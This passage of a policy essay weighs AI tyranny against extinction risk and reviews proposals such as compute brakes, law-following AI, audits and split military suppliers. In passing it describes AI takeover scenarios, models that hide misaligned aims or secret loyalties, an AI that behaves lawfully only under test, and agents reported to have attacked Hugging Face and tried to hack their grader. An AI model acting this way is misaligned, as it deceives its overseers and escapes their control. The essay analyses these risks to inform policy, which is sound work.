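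They could both be partly right. Suppose that strict control comes with protections, such as public research and many competing companies. If the protections survive, the risk of tyranny falls to 6%. If a government drops them and keeps the controls, it rises to 28%. If each outcome is equally likely, the average risk is 17%, as in the model. For control to bring the risk below the original 10%, the protections would need more than an 82% chance of surviving. A critic of Plan A who expects governments to discard its privacy rules will put that chance much lower than Kokotajlo does.

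Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He prefers it because he thinks every alternative is worse. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, the computing expert who rejected the comparison between chips and uranium, uses the same image to argue against strict chip controls. He disputes that they take bullets out of the gun and thinks they may well add some.

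### When one disaster affects another

The model assumes that only one disaster can happen. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23% under either policy, so the comparison would hardly change. The assumption matters more if the disasters have common causes. 80,000 Hours points out that some of the same dynamics could allow either a misaligned AI or the people controlling an AI to seize power. A company far ahead of its rivals is dangerous in both ways. Preventing any company from getting that far ahead could therefore lower the risks in the first and third rows together, without trading one against the other.

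One disaster can also prevent another. A dictator who took over the world might end the race to build more powerful AI, which could stop a misaligned AI from taking over later. In the light-regulation column, 10 of every 100 possible futures end in tyranny, and 15 of the other 90 end in one of the other disasters. If those ten futures avoided tyranny but then faced the same risks as the other 90, one in six of them would still end in another disaster, so preventing ten tyrannies would avoid only about 8.3 disasters.

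This calculation implies that people who think tyranny is much less bad than extinction should accept some tyranny as protection against the other disasters. If tyranny were only a tenth as bad, preventing the ten tyrannies would save the equivalent of one extinction but allow about 1.7 of the other disasters. But the calculation assumes that the dictator's own AI is safe. Plotters would have no reliable way to check this, so some of those tyrannies would probably end in an AI takeover instead of preventing one.

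Finally, one disaster can cause another. A plague that killed millions might lead a frightened public to accept emergency powers that never ended, so preventing misuse would also prevent some tyranny. Tyranny also makes other disasters harder to prevent. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But he adds that such states can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, as when Stalin built nuclear weapons very quickly. A tyranny might therefore enforce a ban on dangerous AI ruthlessly and still not learn that its own laboratory had lost control of a model.

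### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

The model counts an AI takeover as equivalent to extinction, but an AI that took over might leave people alive and even treat them well. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson compares a world ruled by an AI with one ruled by a person who used AI to seize power. He tentatively concludes that rule by the AI would be less bad.

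Davidson starts by comparing the average AI with the average person. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, and people still benefit from bad behaviour when nobody catches them. AI developers can watch a model far more closely during training and reward it for being honest and kind. He found the models of early 2025 nicer and more patient than most people.

But an AI that seized power wouldn't be an average one, since seizing power would be evidence that its training had gone badly wrong. AI values might also vary more widely than human ones, so the worst AIs could be worse than the worst people even if the typical AI were better. Davidson thinks this makes AI takeover look considerably more worrying, though not hopeless. Developers try to teach a model both to have good aims and to accept correction. They might largely succeed at the first but fail at the second, and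 produce an AI that takes over to do things most people would approve of.

Davidson expects people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. Some might be sadistic or want revenge, which he considers less likely in an AI. But a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less reason to hurt anyone.

Davidson's argument depends heavily on how developers train AI. He warned that future models would spend much more of their training on automated tasks that reward success, and less on learning to be kind. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and tried to hack the program grading them, behaved much as that warning would suggest. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader thought Davidson might be right if alignment turned out to be easy, but that this kind of training would probably make it hard.

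Another reader objected that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to kill everyone, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. A third reader was less sure. Past conquerors needed other people's help, so they had a reason to keep some people alive, but a ruler with AI workers, soldiers and even companions might have no such reason. The reader who had warned of extinction replied that people want most things, whether love or fear, from other people. That may be true of most dictators, but it gives little protection to people the dictator has no interest in.

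If an AI takeover in the model is on average 0.6 times as bad as extinction, strict control reduces risk by the equivalent of 6 points of extinction risk instead of 8. It is then the worse option if tyranny is more than about 0.86 times as bad as extinction. Davidson's view therefore strengthens the case against strict control, but only if control raises the risk of tyranny. Someone who shares both his view and Kokotajlo's would have more reason to support control.

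### Can people outlive a tyranny?

Many people would choose almost any dictatorship over extinction, because dictatorships end. As one of Davidson's critics put it, people under a terrible ruler still have a chance of a better world, but extinction would end that chance forever.

Caplan asked whether the great totalitarian states of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or merely unlucky. Nazi Germany fell because other countries defeated it, and he sees no sign that Germans would otherwise have removed Hitler. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Their regimes then faced the problem of succession. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Mikhail Gorbachev later lost control of his reforms, which ended the Soviet Union.

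Policy failure did not bring down these governments. Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of people starved, and that reform came when conditions were better. He thinks the most important reason for reform was that freer countries existed next door. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, but it would then fall behind its neighbours and might eventually lose a war to them.

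A totalitarian world government would have no rival countries to lose to or envy. It would still have to manage succession, and Caplan thought better surveillance would help little with this because the threat came from secret doubters inside the ruling party. He worried more about brain scans that could detect doubters, genetic screening, and drugs that kept a leader alive for centuries. AI may offer a simpler method, since a ruler could leave the army and the ministries to systems that kept obeying his instructions after his death.

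A regime with a 2% chance of falling in any given year would last 50 years on average and would have about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth as much. That would make it far more stable than any regime in Caplan's history, though such stability would be less surprising in a regime with no foreign enemies, no need for workers and no successors to choose.

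The historical record is also very short. Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. North Korea, which he cites as a country that cut itself off, has passed power from father to son twice since 1948 and has lasted longer than the Soviet Union did. It did this without advanced AI, though with considerable help from China.

The claim that people can outlive tyranny is probably right about one country with free neighbours, but much less convincing about a world government run by AI. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that no state has come close to the domination this would require. People who estimate the risk should therefore say which kind of tyranny they mean. If they include every AI-assisted dictatorship, their estimate should be fairly high, but the average harm should be lower because most of those regimes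 might be temporary. Caplan's 5% covers only a world government that lasts a thousand years, so it isn't comparable with nonplus's 23% for rule by fewer than 25 people.

### Could tyranny be worse than no future?

Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and *Stable totalitarianism* calls it as bad or even worse. thedavidsj's reason is that such a future could contain vast suffering and very little freedom. If most lives in it were worse than not living at all, each additional century would add harm, whereas extinction would add none after everyone had died.

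Few dictatorships have been worse than extinction for most of their people. Many East Germans who hated their government still married, raised children and went on holiday. A permanent East Germany would have been a great loss compared with a free country, but hardly worse than nobody being alive.

A few extreme cases could still make the average badness of tyranny high, so people who disagree only about those cases could reach opposite conclusions about strict control. Suppose half of lasting tyrannies destroy 40% of the future's value, four in ten destroy all of it, and one in ten is so cruel that it is three times as bad as extinction. The average tyranny is then 0.9 times as bad as extinction, and strict control is slightly better in the original model. If the cruellest tyrannies are instead ten times as bad as extinction, the average rises to 1.6 and strict control is clearly worse.

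Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects sorting futures into existential catastrophes and everything else. It argues that values and institutions could be locked in this century, with lasting effects on how good the future is. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If so, someone who tries only to keep humanity alive would ignore most of what might become permanent. A fairly mild tyranny could matter a great deal if nobody could ever change it.

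### Reversibility and the burden of proof

When people are this uncertain, they have a reason to prefer mistakes they can undo, and both sides appeal to this. Supporters of a pause on AI development argue that a government can lift it later, while extinction is permanent. Libertarians answer that governments seldom give up emergency powers completely, so a pause may be harder to lift than it looks.

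An expiry date on strict controls could help. If it prevented half of the extra tyranny in the model, strict control would be worse only if tyranny were more than about 2.3 times as bad as extinction. But the controls might expire while AI was still dangerous, which would lose some of the safety they had provided.

Plan A is meant to be reversible. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the deal collapsed, the countries should destroy the data centres they had built since signing it, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one. The plan's last stage would be much harder to reverse. Around 2040, according to Alexander, the governments would give AI systems final control of things such as nuclear weapons, so that the systems could refuse to help with a coup. Plan A makes this step conditional on being very certain that the AI is aligned. If that judgement were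 wrong, a safeguard against a human coup would have given a misaligned AI control of the weapons.

When the evidence is too weak to settle a question, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Caplan would put it on people who want drastic action. He argues that history shows moderation and inaction to be underrated, and that few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. But he accepts that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. Alexander agrees that blocking technology has usually been a terrible bet, but he notes that everyone who wants to block one thinks their own case is the exception. A rule against blocking technology without good reason therefore doesn't settle whether there is good reason to block AI.

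Waiting for clear proof is a problem with both misalignment and tyranny, because the proof might arrive too late to be useful. Kokotajlo warns that a clever misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. An AI secretly loyal to a person might hide that loyalty in the same way, and a government that was becoming a tyranny could classify the evidence.

Each side can call the other's fear speculative because each looks for a different kind of precedent. Libertarians can point out that totalitarian governments have killed more than 100 million civilians, while no AI takeover has killed anyone. But no government has ever ruled the whole world or lasted forever, so permanent global tyranny has no precedent either. People who fear misalignment can point to AI systems that already ignore instructions, but they have to predict that much more capable systems would do so disastrously.

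thedavidsj notes that many people have confidently predicted the end of the world and been wrong. He doesn't think this refutes the people who predict it now, partly because if an earlier prediction of extinction had been right, nobody would be around to count it. Tyranny leaves survivors who can write its history, which may make it seem the more realistic danger even if it is not the more likely one.

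A government should need stronger evidence for policies that add more to the risk of tyranny or are harder to reverse. A requirement to report large training runs adds little to that risk, and a legislature can repeal it, so a modest chance that it prevents a disaster is enough to justify it. A power to switch off every AI chip in the world could add a great deal to the risk. Its supporters need good evidence both that AI is dangerous and that the people who hold this power would give it up.

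## Can power be spread without giving up safety?

An air filter protects people from an engineered virus and is of little use to a dictator. Several people have looked for AI policies that similarly make disasters less likely without giving anybody a power to abuse. Most of the policies they found still need somebody to enforce them, and some reduce one danger by increasing another.

### Defences that need nobody in charge

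Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that his two aims, making defence easier and keeping power from concentrating in a few hands, support each other. Small communities can look after themselves when defence is easy, but when attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody offers to protect them and then stays in charge.

He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers can recognise the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, and hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions within weeks. The virus disappears after about 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive.

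In this story, the epidemic ends without stay-at-home orders largely because of air filters. Suppose each infected person would normally infect five others, and careful people infect nobody. If 60% of people are careful, the average falls from five to two, and the epidemic keeps growing. If filters have already cut the average from five to two, the same careful people bring it down to 0.8, and the epidemic dies out.

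Some of this work has begun, and Buterin points to progress on open-source vaccines and to Community Notes, a system that lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. d/acc doesn't need enforcement, but it does need funding, since an inventor who gives away a vaccine recipe earns nothing from it. Buterin has worked on ways to fund such projects without letting a ministry choose them. Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, with a matching fund making up the difference. A hundred people who give $1 each can therefore raise $10,000, while one person who gives $100 raises only $100. Buterin acknowledges the common criticism that this becomes a popularity contest in which essential but obscure software gets nothing.

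d/acc is mainly an answer to misuse. Better vaccines and safer software would also make life harder for a misaligned AI, though a superintelligent one might find an attack that nobody had prepared for. They would do little against a government that already has tanks.

Buterin found another criticism more compelling. People in AI safety told him that his plan might work over half a century, but that superintelligence could arrive in about six years. So he asked himself what regulation he would support if they were right.

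### An emergency brake on computing

He would start with liability, mostly for the people who use AI, because they decide what it does. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider making developers and hosting companies liable. His most unusual suggestion is to hold owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a disaster. If a rogue AI attacked a power grid from a university's servers, the university would owe damages. This would give universities a strong reason to secure their servers, but a small hospital might be unable to afford either the security or the damages.

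Courts could enforce this, and Taiwan has experimented with liability for false advertising. But Buterin thinks armies are the likeliest source of an AI disaster, and lawsuits rarely reach them. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

If liability were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90–99% for one to two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a secure chip that let it run only if it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could keep one machine running without authorising them all. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

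A dictator would gain little from a brake that also stopped the dictator's own AI. In this respect, such a brake is safer than Plan A's switches, which either of two governments could use. Exempting an army would also be hard. But hospitals and banks couldn't be exempted either, so the more the economy depended on AI, the less willing anyone would be to use the brake.

Each of the three bodies could also halt the world's AI by refusing to sign. If each had a 1% chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, such as a hack or a political quarrel, the chance of a needless halt would be about 3% per year. Requiring only two signatures would make needless halts much rarer, but two bodies would then have to agree to stop a dangerous AI.

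Hidden chips are a bigger problem. Suppose an army secretly has 1% of the world's compute on chips without the lock. If the brake stops 95% of the total, the army has 20% of what remains. Buterin relies on random inspections to find such chips.

Nobody has built this system. Coinlive reports that one critic said the proposal was naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it was daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. He describes liability and the brake as temporary, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. A pause would therefore help only if people used it to build defences.

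### Would going faster protect people better?

Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, is a leading advocate of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. He debated Buterin in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a podcast episode that the venture capital firm a16z posted in April 2026. Verdon holds that faster progress and competition protect people better than slowing down would.

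A good argument for this view is that someone has to enforce any slowdown in technology, and whoever does has power over everyone who complies. People who cheat also gain an advantage over those who don't, which Buterin himself gives as a reason why slowing technology cannot work forever.

In the debate, Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. But he thought reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four, according to Coinlive. His reason was that computing power alone cannot speed up approaches that properly involve people and respect their circumstances.

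If AGI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, delaying it by four years would mean four million more deaths. But extinction would kill over eight billion people, so the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.05 percentage points. The lost benefits are therefore a fairly weak argument against Buterin. A much stronger argument would be that the delay would not reduce the danger, or that enforcing it would create a tyranny.

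Competition also protects people only while the competitors are closely matched, and an intelligence explosion could leave one company far ahead. Buterin made a similar point to 80,000 Hours. Verdon's approach would therefore work best if AI progress stayed fairly steady.

### Making the leaders share

Governments could try to keep competitors close together by making the leaders share what they have. In *Balance of Power*, a late 2025 essay, Buterin calls this mandatory diffusion. He gives the example of the European Union, which made phone companies adopt a common charging socket. He also suggests a tax that would be higher for more proprietary products and zero if the company published its technology.

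Cotra's more direct rule for AI would require a company to let anyone buy any model it uses internally, so that it could not keep a far better AI to itself and use it to design weapons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a government's dependence on a company's AI could give the company political power even if its leaders never sought it.

Cotra's rule would make misuse more likely. Under it, Anthropic would have had to either stop using Claude Mythos Preview or sell it, with all its hacking skill, to everyone, including criminals.

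A company could also get around the rule by charging a price nobody could pay, or by using an unfinished version that it did not count as a model. Cotra accepts that a third party would have to check compliance. Nobody seems to have tried the rule yet, but the AI Futures Project also wants to limit the gap between what AI companies' employees can use and what is available to everyone else.

Davidson and colleagues would share different skills with different people:

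| What the AI is good at | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Political strategy | The public if possible, and otherwise groups such as auditors, employees and all political parties |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, auditors and public safety institutes |
| Designing weapons | Very few people, with several government bodies supervising them |

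This is safer than selling everything, but somebody has to decide who belongs on each list. It also assumes that developers can separate the skills, and Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests this is hard.

Cotra thinks it would be difficult to make sure that several companies always have equally good AI, and that doing so would leave them less time for alignment. One of her readers suggested preventing AI from matching human researchers instead. That would avoid the problem of sharing, but it would need a limit on AI development and someone to enforce it.

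### AI that obeys the law

Cotra's second rule is that companies must train their models to obey the law rather than the company. They would also need internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly retraining a model.

Legal scholars call this law-following AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) covers AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and could therefore break the law as people do. It proposes giving such agents legal duties without the rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that are not legal persons. For example, an inheritance that the heirs have not yet divided can owe tax.

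O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that before a government trusts AI agents with public power, it should check that they would obey the law even when told to break it. A law-following agent would refuse to arrest members of parliament for a president who had no authority to order it, and would refuse to help a terrorist make a virus. But a misaligned agent might also pass the check if it had learned to behave lawfully only during tests.

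The rule that AI must follow the law is much weaker when the lawmaker is the threat. On 23 March 1933, the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The police had already arrested many Communist members under an emergency decree that the president had signed using his constitutional powers. A law-following AI would have had trouble telling when to stop obeying, and after the vote it might have carried out almost anything the cabinet decreed.

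Even a democracy can pass laws that people are right to disobey. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required American officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Many Northerners hid the escapees, but AI police that followed the law would have sent them back.

Someone also has to interpret unclear laws. Davidson and colleagues consider training an AI to follow a rule as its writer intended, but the writer could have intentions that nobody else can see in the text. The AI could instead predict what a court or committee would decide. That is closer to how law works now, but an AI that always deferred to a committee would let the committee stage a coup.

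A few rules that a new law cannot override could reduce this problem. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. A ruler facing an uprising would then still need human soldiers who were willing to shoot. Davidson and colleagues also want to forbid some acts that may be legal, such as building a secret loyalty into a model.

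Fixed rules take decisions away from future voters, so there should be few of them. A government might also refuse to buy AI with such rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But the company can rewrite that document, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government may react to a supplier that sets conditions.

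Scholars are still working on these questions. More than forty met in August 2025, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without presenting a consensus.

### Audits and rival suppliers

Requiring an AI to obey the law doesn't protect people if the AI has a secret loyalty. In experiments by Lamerton and Roger, auditors who could only question a model mostly missed such loyalties, while checks of the training data did better. Davidson and colleagues would therefore let auditors examine a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced both.

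Davidson and colleagues also propose making it harder to build secret loyalties into an AI model. Different teams would control different stages of training, and several people would review all the code. The company would record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so that anyone could later check whether somebody had altered it. These measures would have to be effective even against the company's senior executives. Davidson and colleagues want governments to require them through purchasing contracts, regulation and legislation.

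Alignment audits can reduce the risk of both a human coup and an AI takeover. In a discussion of the coup report, one participant pointed out that a government that feared a human coup might insist on many more of these audits. The same audits could find a misaligned AI. The participant warned that other measures against coups could make an AI takeover more likely, which would be a mistake for anyone who thinks an AI takeover is ten times worse than a human coup.

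Davidson and colleagues also want armies to buy AI from several independent developers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any one developer has built a secret loyalty into its models. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that plotters control the whole force. With four, the chance that they control all of it falls to about one in 160,000, but the chance that they control at least a quarter rises to about 19%.

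If Davidson is right that plotters might need only a tenth of the machines when the rest do nothing, using four suppliers could make a coup more likely than using one. Splitting supply works only if the loyal systems, or the soldiers beside them, would resist. Davidson and colleagues also suggest a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, but plotters who gained control of it could disable loyal weapons.

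Different AI suppliers may also share a weakness, which would defeat the kind of division that Sahoo and Shenk propose. For example, a country might be able to recover from a coup through its army, its national guard or its courts. If each used a different supplier, plotters would have to corrupt all three suppliers, unless they all ran on one company's cloud, in which case corrupting that company would be enough.

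The Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies are a first step, but they do not show that one company's systems could stop another's.

### The plan next door

In response to Plan A, a LessWrong reader objected that alongside every plan to protect the public, there is another in which the people in charge keep the power. Most of these proposals face the same objection.

The three bodies that sign for the world's chips could agree to leave some of their own chips without locks. Governments could cut off opposition parties' access to the best AI. Rivalry between the powerful might not prevent this, because they could make a deal that excluded everyone else. The reader compared relying on rivalry to hoping that one of several misaligned AIs would side with humanity against the others. A well-informed public could insist on the protections, but the reader was very pessimistic about that and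 thought only shutting down AI development could avoid concentrating power.

Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that advanced AI concentrates power by default, but replied that concentration comes in degrees. That seems right as far as it goes, since a plan can be worth having even if it spreads power imperfectly. The objection also applies to the alternatives. Governments could use a shutdown to ban everyone else's AI while secretly continuing with their own. If nobody has a plan, the leader of the race keeps the power without breaking any promises.

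Davidson and colleagues give further reasons to think that protections could survive. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, and people who would lose their access to AI have a reason to fight for it. Some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. As long as nobody knows who will end up with the strongest AI, even powerful people have a reason to want limits on whoever does.

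That last reason favours acting early. In 1947, Congress proposed limiting presidents to two terms but exempted Harry Truman, the sitting president. Politicians find it easier to limit a future president than the present one, and limiting a president who already had a loyal AI workforce would probably be harder still.

The objection is weakest against defensive technology. A government can stop sharing a model or publishing an audit, but to take back people's air filters it would have to collect them from each home.

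The table gives a rough judgement of how each proposal would affect the three dangers.

| Proposal | Tyranny | Misuse | Misalignment | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive technology (d/acc) | Lowers it a little | Lowers it | Lowers it a little | Nobody, but donors or governments must pay |
| Liability | Little effect | Lowers it | Lowers it, except in armies | Courts |
| Emergency compute cut | Could go either way, because hidden chips gain value | Lowers it for a while | Lowers it for a while | Chip makers, inspectors and three international bodies |
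| Faster progress and competition | Lowers it if rivals stay close | Probably raises it | Probably raises it | Nobody |
| Selling every model used internally | Lowers it | Raises it | Could go either way, because outsiders can test models but rivals catch up | An independent inspector |
| Access for selected groups | Lowers it if the lists are fair | May raise it slightly | Lowers it if auditors are included | Developers, under contract or law |
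| AI that obeys the law | Lowers it until a ruler controls the law | Lowers it | Little effect if the AI only pretends to obey | Developers, buyers and courts |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Lowers it | Little effect | Lowers it | Independent auditors with full access |
| Several military suppliers | Lowers it only if loyal systems would resist | Little effect | Lowers it if the models have different flaws | Defence ministries |
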